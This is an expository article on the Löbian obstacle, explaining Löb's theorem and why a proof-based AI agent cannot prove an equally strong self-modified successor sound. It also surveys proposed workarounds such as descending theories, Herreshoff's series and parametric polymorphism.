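# The Löbian Obstacle: Why an Agent Cannot Prove Its Own Successor Trustworthy, and What Changes When Trust Is Not Based on Proof

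## Formal proof and agents that build their successors

The Löbian obstacle is a result in mathematical logic about computer programs that take an action only once they have a formal proof that it achieves their goal. Such a program, or agent, may be able to build another like it or rewrite its own code. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that if the new agent works the same way and reasons from axioms as strong as the old agent's, the old agent cannot prove the general statement that whatever the new agent proves is true. In the most straightforward version of the design, an agent can approve only successors with weaker axioms, and those can approve only successors with weaker axioms still. The obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb because it follows from a theorem he published in 1955.

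The problem matters most to people who expect AI systems to improve themselves. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they aimed to ensure that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

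### What a formal system is

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a system for the whole numbers. It has a symbol 0 for zero and a symbol S for "the number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). Here is a complete proof that 1 + 1 = 2.

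1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). This is the second addition axiom with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0. This is the first addition axiom with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0. Line 2 allows us to replace S0 + 0 in line 1 by S0.

Checking a proof doesn't require knowing what the symbols mean. A program can compare each line with the axioms and rules, and it will always finish with a yes or a no. Finding a proof is much harder. As Peter Suber explains in *Gödel's Proof*, a system of this kind has a mechanical test for whether a list of lines is a proof, but usually none for whether a given sentence has a proof. A program can try every possible list of lines in order of length. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

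Logicians use the letter T for an arbitrary formal system. They say that T proves φ, and write T ⊢ φ, when a derivation of φ exists in T, whether or not anyone has written it down. A system is stronger than T if it proves everything T proves and more. ZF, the usual set theory, is far stronger than PA in this sense, once we translate PA's sentences about numbers into sentences about sets.

### Sentences about numbers that are also about proofs

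The language of PA can describe numbers but has no terms for proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel found that numbers are enough, because one can code formulas as numbers without losing information. Suppose the symbols "0", "S", "=" and "+" have the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4. A string of symbols is coded by using their codes as the exponents of successive primes. The formula 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 3, 1, so its number is 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Factoring 270 gives the formula back.

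Facts about formulas then become facts about numbers. For example, "this formula begins with 0" becomes "this number is divisible by 2 but not by 4". A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number by the same method, and "each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines" becomes a long but purely arithmetical property of that number. This gives a relation between numbers that holds exactly when m is the number of a proof of formula number n. The sentence "there is an m that stands in this relation to n" is therefore true exactly when formula n has a proof. This is the provability predicate, usually written □φ and read "φ is provable". It is long when written out, but it is an ordinary claim about whole numbers, of the same sort as "there is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes".

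Once □φ is available, three different claims are easy to run together:

- T proves φ. A derivation exists whose last line is φ.
- T proves □φ. A derivation exists whose last line is the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in T".
- φ is true. The numbers really are as φ describes them, whatever T does or does not prove.

If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because the proof of φ is coded by a particular number and T can carry out the calculation that checks it. The reverse inference, from "T proves □φ" to "T proves φ", requires assuming that T does not prove false claims about the existence of proofs. Inferring that φ is true because T proves it requires assuming that T's axioms are true. Truth does not guarantee provability either, since by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted.

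### Consistency, soundness and two theorems

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥, a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses T's consistency inside arithmetic. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove false sentences, and this difference matters greatly for an agent that acts on its conclusions.

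Gödel's second incompleteness theorem supplies the example. Such a system cannot prove its own consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013) puts it, "assuming it is indeed consistent". In symbols:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

The proviso is needed because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. A proof in PA that PA is consistent would show that PA is inconsistent.

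If PA is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "PA proves a contradiction". Otherwise PA could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false. The enlarged system proves that a derivation of 0 = 1 exists in PA, though a search for that derivation would never end. It also proves that it can derive 0 = 1 itself, which it can't. An agent reasoning in this system would never contradict itself, but it would be wrong about what its own proof search would find.

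What one wants from a reasoner, then, is soundness. No single arithmetical sentence can express "everything T proves is true", because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences (a theorem of Alfred Tarski's). Logicians state soundness one sentence at a time, as the collection of all statements of the form □φ → φ, "if φ is provable in T, then φ". This collection is the soundness schema. Löb's theorem settles which of its members T can prove:

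If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

So T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only where it already proves φ, and there the conditional adds nothing. For example, anyone who relies on PA will grant that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then the conjecture is true. But PA does not prove this conditional unless it proves the conjecture itself. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that the system is consistent, so a system that proved it would, by Löb's theorem, prove ⊥.

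In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb (1955) proved that it is in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, and at his referee's suggestion he added the general result now called Löb's theorem.

An outsider can still trust T. A mathematician who believes that PA is sound can add all of PA's soundness schema to PA as new axioms. The resulting system is strictly stronger and proves that PA is consistent, but it cannot prove all of its own soundness schema, just as PA cannot prove all of PA's.

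### Why rewriting oneself is building a successor

An agent that can edit its own code and an agent that can build a second machine face almost the same choice. Each must decide which program to run and whether that program will serve its goal. The word "successor" can therefore cover both the separate machine and the agent's own later version. The main practical difference is that a builder may stay around to supervise its successor, while an agent that overwrites itself no longer exists to do so.

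Even an agent that changes nothing about itself has a successor in this sense, namely itself a minute later. The article *Vingean reflection* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, gives the example of a chess program that can decide whether to keep thinking. The program would have no reason to spend another minute on a position if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing. It has to expect those thoughts to be good without yet knowing what they are.

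That last condition is the Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge: an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact thoughts and actions. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves. Had they been able to say, in each position, what Deep Blue would play, they could have played those moves themselves and been as strong as the machine. They knew how it searched through possible continuations and how it scored the positions it reached, and on that basis they had good grounds to think that it would try to win and would be effective at it. (Grounds of this sort can disappoint. An earlier version had lost a match to Kasparov in 1996.)

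The argument has limits, since some moves of a strong player are predictable, such as an immediate checkmate. One can also always learn exactly what a program will do by running it, but this takes all the time and computation the program needs, which defeats the purpose of having a faster or better-informed successor. Still, nobody can list in advance all the choices of a more capable agent and approve them one by one.

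A parent agent therefore has to prove a general statement, that for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a achieves the goal. It cannot prove "my successor will do a, and a is good" for each a. Research on "tiling" agents, which approve successors of the same design, as one tile repeats across a floor, makes this a rule. The parent may mention its successor's actions only in such general statements.

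Suppose the successor acts only on proofs, and the parent knows this from reading its code. The parent can conclude that whenever the successor takes an action a, the sentence "a achieves the goal" is provable. But the parent needs to conclude that a achieves the goal. That step requires the soundness schema for the successor's system, and Löb's theorem applies to it. The parent could avoid the problem by inspecting each proof, since it can accept any proof in a system it uses itself. But then the successor could not act until the parent had approved the proof, and a parent that has overwritten itself cannot inspect anything.

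Deep Blue's programmers managed without any proof, but one reason to require proof of an agent is that it may rewrite itself many times. If each of a thousand successive rewrites has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them go right is about 37 percent. A proof from true axioms has no such error rate for the mathematical description it covers, though the hardware could still fail and the description might not match the world. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed such a program in 2003, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

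### Where the 2013 paper came from

At the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference of the institute that later became MIRI, Yudkowsky gave a talk on open problems in "Friendly" AI, his term for AI whose goals are good for humanity. Commenters in a discussion thread, *official videos from the singularity summit*, argued over several of these problems, including how to develop a theory of uncertainty about logical facts for agents with limited time to think. They also argued over how to derive a person's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, from a detailed model of how that person decides.

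*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* was the second publication in the series "Open Problems in Friendly AI". The announcement of the draft credits the research to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. They refined it substantially at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano, and again at a second workshop in April 2013. The draft ran to about 20,000 words, and the October 2013 version was still labelled "early draft". That label is less of a concern for the obstacle itself, which follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines that any logician can check, than for the paper's ways of getting round it. These are harder to assess because a consistent system can still be one that no one would want an agent to reason in.

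Research on this subject has continued beyond proof-based designs. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski and colleagues look for arguments that an agent's desirable properties will persist through its successors. They argue that this work is needed because powerful AI systems may gain access to their own source code or neural weights and change them, and that it is a sensible precaution even for those who think they have ruled that out.

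An agent cannot foresee what a more capable successor will do, and it cannot prove that a successor with an equally strong proof system reasons soundly. It therefore needs some other good reason to let the successor act. Some proposals change the logic, and others replace proof with probabilities, tests or a record of past success. Each may remove the difficulty or only move it into an assumption that is harder to see.

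## Why a proof-based agent cannot approve an equally strong successor

Löb's theorem blocks a parent's inference from "my successor has proved this" to "this is true". The proof is worth giving in full because it is short and because some attempts to avoid the obstacle use systems in which one of its lines fails.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any sentence in its language. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, for which T proves

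L ↔ (□L → φ).

So L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". L refers to itself through a calculation, because it can't contain its own code number, whose numeral would be longer than the whole sentence. The formula "if putting the number x into the blank of formula number x gives a provable sentence, then φ" has a blank x and some code number b. Putting b into its blank gives L. L therefore refers to the sentence made by putting b into the blank of formula number b, which is L itself. T can confirm this by arithmetic.

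Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence above.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). This follows from line 1 by *necessitation*: if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). This follows from line 2 by *distribution*: T proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
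4. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ). This is distribution again.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ). This combines lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → □□L. This is *internal necessitation*: T itself proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.
7. □L → □φ. This combines lines 5 and 6.
8. □L → φ. This combines line 7 with the assumption □φ → φ.
9. L. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so the left-hand side follows.
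10. □L. This is necessitation applied to line 9.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

Necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation are the three derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays set out conditions of this kind in the 1930s, and Löb reduced them to these three.

The proof uses the assumption that the system proves □φ → φ only at line 8. Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ, true or false. An old verbal paradox shows why line 8 matters. Suppose the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" is true. Then its "if" part holds, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence says. So it is true, and Santa Claus exists. L has the same form, with "provable" in place of "true". That change normally blocks the argument, because line 7 yields only that φ is *provable*. A system that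 also proves □φ → φ can get from there to φ itself, which lets it complete the argument.

With the contradiction ⊥ in place of φ, the same lines prove Gödel's second theorem. L becomes equivalent to "if L is provable, then ⊥", which means "L is not provable", the sentence Gödel used. Line 7 becomes □L → □⊥, so if L is provable, T is inconsistent. If T also proves its own consistency, as assumed here, line 8 proves that L is unprovable, line 9 proves L, line 10 proves that L is provable, and line 11 is a contradiction.

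Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but doesn't prove φ. Then T with ¬φ added is consistent. This larger system proves both □φ → φ and ¬φ, so it proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the larger system is consistent. The larger system therefore proves its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's theorem.

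### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff number their agents backwards, so A1 is the parent and A0 is the successor it is considering building. Both reason in T and want to achieve a goal G.

A1 can't expect a guarantee that A0 will achieve G, because A0 may search for a proof and never find one. The model therefore includes a null outcome, in which nothing important happens, and A1 requires only that A0 bring about either G or the null outcome. Safe(a) denotes the sentence "if the agent does a, then either G or the null outcome results". A0 does a only once it has proved Safe(a).

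By reading A0's code, A1 can prove two things:

- For every action a, if A0 does a, then □Safe(a).
- If A0 does nothing, then nothing changes.

A1 needs to prove a third:

- For every action a, if A0 does a, then Safe(a).

The only difference between what A1 has and what it needs is the box. To remove it, A1 would have to prove that □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a. This is the soundness schema for T, with Safe(a) as φ. Since the Vingean principle doesn't let A1 go through A0's actions one at a time, A1 needs the schema in a form with a variable: for every number n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n). This form covers actions because they can have code numbers, just as formulas do.

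If T proved that general statement, it would also prove the instance for each action, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove Safe(a) for every action available to A0, however destructive. A conditional like Safe(a) can hold trivially if no agent ever does a, but A0 acts on such proofs and would take that action. So if T is sound, A1 never finds the proof it needs and never builds A0.

The mathematician Nik Weaver described the same problem between a machine and its assistant in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). A machine M may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system and reports when it has proved A. M can conclude from the report that A is provable, but it can't infer A from that. It therefore has to fetch the assistant's proof and check it line by line,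 although it already knows the check will succeed.

The obstacle also arises when goals are not all or nothing. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found it in an agent that compares expected utilities, which are averages of possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose a different action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If a simple checker verifies the proof, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

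The designers have a good argument that such an agent never does worse than its default. It either takes the default or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good, and the designers believe that what T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to approve a new version of itself by the same argument, but the argument depends on T's soundness. If the old version could prove in T that everything the new version proves in T is true, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove the absurd claim that every possible action is at least as good as the new version's default, whatever the new version observes.

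An agent that leaves its code unchanged is its own successor, so it can't approve staying as it is either, at least not on the grounds that it will keep reasoning well.

### Two registers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give a small example in which the agent can enter a number in each of two registers. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the agent gains $20. If it enters anything else, it loses $1,000. If it leaves the registers alone, it gets nothing, which is the null outcome. A1 could easily work out that the winning numbers are 2 and 6, but suppose it wants to hand the job to A0, as it would with a harder puzzle.

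Let Win(x, y) be the statement that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. A0 enters x and y only if it has a proof of Win(x, y). To approve A0, A1 has to prove that for all x and y, if Win(x, y) is provable, then it is true. If A1 could prove this, it could prove the case for 3 and 5, □Win(3, 5) → Win(3, 5). By Löb's theorem, it could then prove Win(3, 5), which is false because 3 × 5 = 15.

A1 can easily prove that 3 and 5 lose, but it can't prove that A0 will never prove that they win. Since T refutes Win(3, 5), the conditional □Win(3, 5) → Win(3, 5) is equivalent to "T does not prove Win(3, 5)". If T refutes a sentence and does not also prove it, then T is consistent, so proving the conditional would amount to proving T's consistency. A1 therefore turns down the chance of $20 because it can't rule out that its own arithmetic is inconsistent.

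An agent that weighed probabilities would hand the job over if it were more than about 98 percent confident in A0, since at that level the chance of gaining $20 balances the chance of losing $1,000. Hardly any mathematician would put their confidence in the consistency of ordinary arithmetic that low. A proof-based agent can't use such a judgement, because it acts only on what it can prove.

A1 can avoid the problem when a finite calculation can settle the goal. In the register example, it could build a successor that adds and multiplies the two numbers before entering them and goes ahead only if it gets 8 and 12. T can prove that a correctly built adder and multiplier give correct results, so A1 could approve this successor without appealing to soundness. This doesn't work when the successor has to rely on a claim about infinitely many cases, for example that a controller will never open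 a certain valve at high pressure, however long it runs. A proof is often the only evidence available for such a claim, and then A1 again has to trust the system in which the successor found the proof.

### Letting a proof that a proof exists count

If the box in □A is the problem, an agent could follow a more generous rule that lets it act on a proof of □A whenever it could act on a proof of A. Weaver shows that this rule solves the assistant's case. It also solves a related case, in which the agent has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

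Letting an agent act on a proof that an action is provably safe, rather than a proof that it is safe, doesn't solve the problem of successors. Suppose A0 requires a proof of Safe(a). A1 learns from A0's code that everything A0 does is provably safe, so A1 can build A0 only if A1's own rule accepts sentences with one box, such as □Safe(a). A2 can then build A1 only if its rule accepts two boxes, and A3 needs three. Each successor therefore accepts fewer boxes than its parent, and the line ends at A0, which accepts none. A rule that accepts any number of boxes doesn't help either, because the parent learns only that some number of boxes is enough for its successor's actions, not which number, and the rule doesn't accept a sentence of that form.

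Weaver gives two more cases that the generous rule doesn't cover. In one, the machine may act only if a statement A(n) holds for every number n, and it has proved that each instance is provable. It still can't conclude that A(n) holds for every n. For example, let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n is not such a code, T can show this by a finite check. If n is such a code, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that every instance is provable. But the statement that A(n) holds for every n is equivalent to the consistency of T, which T can't prove if it is consistent.

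The other case is a proof of "either A, or A is provable". The rule doesn't accept this sentence because it is neither A nor □A, even though intuitively it should be enough to act on, since A follows either way.

Removing the boxes from a provable sentence can make it false. Weaver gives an example. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing "PA proves" from both halves of this conditional leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

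A single rule that covers every depth at once also fails. Suppose an action is acceptable if it is safe *or* if it is provably acceptable. This rule permits every action, even though it seems that a chain of "provably acceptable" would have to end in a proof of actual safety. By the definition, T proves for each action that if the action is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, just as it proves Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability. Under this rule A0 may enter 3 and 5.

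### Successors with weaker theories

A parent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Write T+1 for T with its soundness schema added, in the form that allows a free variable. An agent that reasons in T+1 can accept any statement that it knows T proves, so it can build a successor that reasons in T. Similarly, an agent that reasons in T+2, which adds the soundness schema of T+1, can build a successor that reasons in T+1. If T is sound, all these systems are sound, because each step adds only true statements.

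Fallenstein and Soares start from the usual axioms of set theory and build seven levels above them. An agent that starts at level seven drops one level each time it rewrites itself. After seven rewrites it reasons in plain set theory and can't justify another rewrite in the same way.

Starting at an infinite level doesn't help. Let T+ω be the system that has all the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. A parent in T+ω can trust each of these systems, so it can give its successor a theory T+n with n as large as it likes. But it has to choose some n, and after that the level can drop only finitely many times. The parent can't trust T+ω itself, even though any given proof in T+ω uses only finitely many axioms and therefore belongs to some T+n. It trusts each T+n through a separate axiom, but it has no proof of the single statement that all of them are sound, and Löb's theorem shows that it can't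 have one.

The ordinals extend counting into the infinite, past ω to ω+1, ω+2, ω·2, ω² and far beyond. Any descending sequence of ordinals is finite. From ω+2 one can step down to ω+1 and then to ω, but the next step must land on an ordinary number, and only finitely many steps remain from there. So a line of ever weaker successors must end, wherever it begins.

The strength that each generation loses is real mathematical ability, as Goodstein sequences illustrate. To construct one, you write a starting number using powers of 2, with any exponents written the same way. You then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1, write the result using powers of 3, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26. This is 2×3² + 2×3 + 2, so the next number is 2×4² + 2×4 + 2 − 1 = 41, followed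 by 60 and 83. This sequence eventually reaches 0, even though it looks as if it will grow forever, and the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA can't prove this. For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends, and PA can even prove that all these individual proofs exist. But PA can't conclude from this that every sequence ends, because it lacks the axiom that whatever PA proves is true. PA+1 has that axiom, so it proves Goodstein's theorem.

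Suppose the agent's job is to decide whether a machine that runs Goodstein sequences will stop on every number a user might type in. A parent reasoning in PA+1 can prove that it will and switch the machine on. A successor reasoning in PA has to leave it off, or ask for the number first and look for a proof, which may be extremely long, about that number alone.

Losing one level per rewrite seems to matter little in practice. If T is sound, then so is T+n for n equal to 10 to the power of 100, and this system is easy to describe. An agent that started there and rewrote itself every second would still have levels left after the last stars burned out. This is a strong engineering objection to the obstacle, but it doesn't give a design that tiles. Each agent still prefers, by its own standards, a theory that it can't pass on. To choose a starting point, the designers also had to trust every level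 at once, which none of their agents can do. Fallenstein and Soares didn't find the countdown particularly satisfactory either, though they thought it might point the way to better ideas. Other theories avoid the descent but have other drawbacks.

### What a parent can still approve

If T is sound, A1 can prove neither that A0 will act on a false theorem nor that it never will. A1 refuses to approve A0 because its rule requires a proof, not because it has concluded that A0 is unreliable.

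The theorem also does not stop A1 from learning from A0, since A1 can still check and accept any proof that A0 hands over. A team of proof-based agents could work together this way indefinitely, as long as they exchange complete proofs and not just reports that proofs exist.

A1 can also approve many successors that don't act on proofs. It can use T to prove properties of a program that sorts a list or keeps a room at 20 degrees by analyzing the program's code, just as people already verify some software. The obstacle concerns successors that choose their actions based on what they can prove in a system at least as strong as the parent's.

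An agent can approve some successors that act on proofs and are close to it in strength. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for every formula. By a standard result, PA proves the soundness schema for any finite set of its own axioms. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore approve a successor that uses, say, PA's first billion axioms. Few proofs anyone has written down would need more than that. The successor is still strictly weaker than its parent, and any successor it builds by the same method will be weaker again.

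### Three principles that conflict only together

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff traced the obstacle to three principles that each seem reasonable. The Vingean principle requires a parent to trust its successor without predicting its exact actions. The tiling principle requires an agent's rule for acting to approve building agents with the same rule. The naturalistic principle requires an agent to regard itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the world, and so to use the same rule for building or changing a mind as for any other act. They argued that the obstacle appears only when all three principles apply.

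Without the Vingean principle, A1 could work out that A0 will enter 2 and 6, check that these numbers win, and so justify building A0. A1 would not have to trust A0's proofs in general, but it would also have no use for A0, because it would already have found the winning numbers itself. If the tiling principle is dropped instead, A1 can build a successor with a weaker theory and accept that theories will keep getting weaker with each generation.

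Giving up the naturalistic principle is more interesting, because it removes the obstacle without weakening the theory. The agent follows two rules. For an external action, such as entering numbers in a register, it must prove that the action achieves G. For an internal action, meaning a change to itself, it must prove only that the new version will follow the same two rules. A1 can prove this by reading the new code. It never has to show that what the new version proves is true, so it never has to infer φ from □φ.

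Many formal models of an ideal agent have a boundary of this kind built in. AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, receives observations from its environment and sends actions back, but is not part of that environment. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, it takes for granted that its future versions will choose well. An agent that sees its future versions as part of the world has to convince itself that they will.

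The two-rule agent relies on T being sound but never examines whether it is. A1 approves the new version because it follows the right procedure. If T were inconsistent, the new version could prove that 3 and 5 win and lose $1,000, and A1 would still have approved it. The designers decided that T was sound when they wrote the rules, and nothing in the agent's reasoning bears on whether they were right. The rule for internal actions also lets an agent approve rewriting itself into a program that only repeats that rewrite, because every step leads to a version that follows the rules. Such an agent would never act on the registers.

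The boundary is also hard to draw. Installing a faster processor changes the agent itself, but it requires acting on the outside world, for example with a robot arm and a screwdriver. Copying the agent's code to a rented server could count as changing itself or as building something new. If the designers classify the copy as external, the agent has to prove that the copy will achieve G, and the Löbian obstacle returns. A real system might also run on many computers, with no single machine that is the agent. Having different rules on each side of the boundary also creates loopholes. If the designers prohibit certain changes to the agent's own code, it can build an outside machine that makes those changes.

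## Proof systems that allow an endless chain of successors, and what they give up

The countdown of weaker theories ends because it has a bottom. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also considers series with no bottom, in which every theory has another one after it. The first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, the next agent in T₂, and so on forever. (The numbers here go up from parent to successor.)

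### A series that fails because its members are alike

Suppose each theory Tₙ consists of PA plus the soundness schema of the next theory. For every formula φ it has the axiom

□ₙ₊₁φ → φ,

where □ₙ₊₁φ means that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ. As before, φ may have a free variable, so that one axiom covers all of a successor's possible actions. The definition looks circular, since each theory's axioms mention the next theory, but the trick that lets the sentence L refer to itself makes this definition legitimate too.

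An agent in T₀ can approve a successor in T₁, which can approve one in T₂, and so on without end, but every theory in the series is inconsistent. This is true even though no theory in the series has an axiom about its own soundness, which makes it seem that Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The problem is that the theories share one definition, with only the number changed, so any argument in T₀ about T₁ that doesn't depend on the particular numbers also works in T₁ as an argument about T₂. Let B be the sentence "every theory in the series is inconsistent".

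1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Every Tₙ includes PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. In symbols, Tₙ proves □ₙ₊₁⊥.
3. Tₙ has the axiom □ₙ₊₁⊥ → ⊥, so Tₙ proves ⊥.
4. This works for every n, so B is true.

PA can formalize this argument. It therefore proves "if PA proves B, then B", and by Löb's theorem it proves B. What PA proves is true, so the whole series is inconsistent, even though no agent in it has to trust its own theory. Löb's theorem still applies because the agents all share PA, which is strong enough to formalize the pattern.

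### Herreshoff's repair

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to spoil the pattern. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF". In the repaired series, Tₙ has the axioms

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

An agent in Tₙ now trusts its successor only on the condition ψ(n), that n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. For any particular n, PA is strong enough to check this by decoding n. If ZF is consistent, no n encodes such a proof, so Tₙ proves ψ(n) and therefore every statement □ₙ₊₁φ → φ. Each agent can then approve the next, as in the naive series.

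But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for *all* n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent, which even ZF can't do. Step 3 of the argument above needs ψ(n) for every n at once, so the argument no longer works.

Some other argument might still produce a contradiction, so Herreshoff's series needs a consistency proof. ZF, which can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, can prove the series consistent.

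Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. Then it proves a false sentence. The axioms of PA are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so one of the added axioms must be false. An axiom of the form ψ(0) → (□₁φ → φ) is false only if ψ(0) is true, T₁ proves φ, and φ is false. So T₁ also proves a false sentence. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves a false sentence, and so on down the series. Hence ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.

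ZF therefore proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it is, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because T₀ proves everything they prove.

### What the repaired theories get wrong

The first argument still works after the repair, but for a different sentence. Let C be "every theory in the series proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves C. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof in Tₙ then splits into two cases. If ψ(n) holds, the axiom applies, so what Tₙ₊₁ proves is true and ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) fails, then n encodes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is inconsistent. Either way, Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. This works for every n, so C follows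 from the supposition that PA proves C. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C without the supposition, as before.

So every theory in Herreshoff's series proves that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. T₀ proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, but it also proves, for each specific number, that this number does not encode one. T₀ is consistent but false in the same way as PA with the added axiom "PA proves a contradiction".

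An agent could act on this mistake. If its goal is for a certain valve to open at some time, it could build a machine that searches through the proofs of ZF and opens the valve when it finds a contradiction. T₀ proves that this machine will succeed, but if ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever and the valve stays shut.

### One theory with an unknown number

Benja Fallenstein's alternative, parametric polymorphism, keeps the same theory for every generation. (A later version goes by the name model polymorphism, and researchers have implemented it in the proof assistant HOL.) Take PA and add a new symbol κ, which stands for a whole number. No axiom fixes which number it is. Call the resulting theory Tκ, write □ for "provable in Tκ", and write φ[κ−1] for the formula φ with κ−1 in place of κ. For every formula φ, Tκ has the axiom

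κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1]).

If φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom reduces to "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true". This is the soundness schema that Löb's theorem rules out, except for the condition κ > 0, which Tκ can't prove. In the proof of Löb's theorem, line 8 becomes "if κ > 0, then □L → φ", and line 9 becomes "if κ > 0, then L". Line 10 needs a proof of L itself, so the argument stops there. Adding κ > 0 to the theory's own axioms would make it inconsistent.

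Induction shows that the axioms of Tκ are true whatever number κ stands for.

- When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so every added axiom holds trivially.
- Suppose the axioms are all true when κ is n. Then everything that Tκ proves is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n+1. The axiom claims that if Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ−1 in place of κ. But κ−1 is n, and we have just seen that every theorem is true for n. So the axioms hold for n+1.

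Replacing κ with κ−1 makes the second step work. Without it, the axiom for n+1 would be that theorems are true for n+1, which is what the induction is meant to prove.

To use the theory, an agent needs a goal with a time limit, such as avoiding disaster for a set number of steps. It takes an action only after proving that no disaster will follow within κ steps. Suppose it considers building a successor with the same theory and rule, which will act one step later. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove, because no disaster can happen in zero steps. If κ is positive, the parent can see from the successor's code that the successor will act only on a proof that the κ steps after its own turn are safe. By the axiom, the first κ−1 of those steps really are safe. The parent itself checks the one step before the successor's turn, which brings the total to the κ steps its rule requires. It can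 therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way.

An outside observer can conclude that no disaster ever happens, because the theorem "no disaster happens within κ steps" is true for every value of κ. The agent can't draw this conclusion because it knows only that the next κ steps are safe, and it has to reason as if its future ended there.

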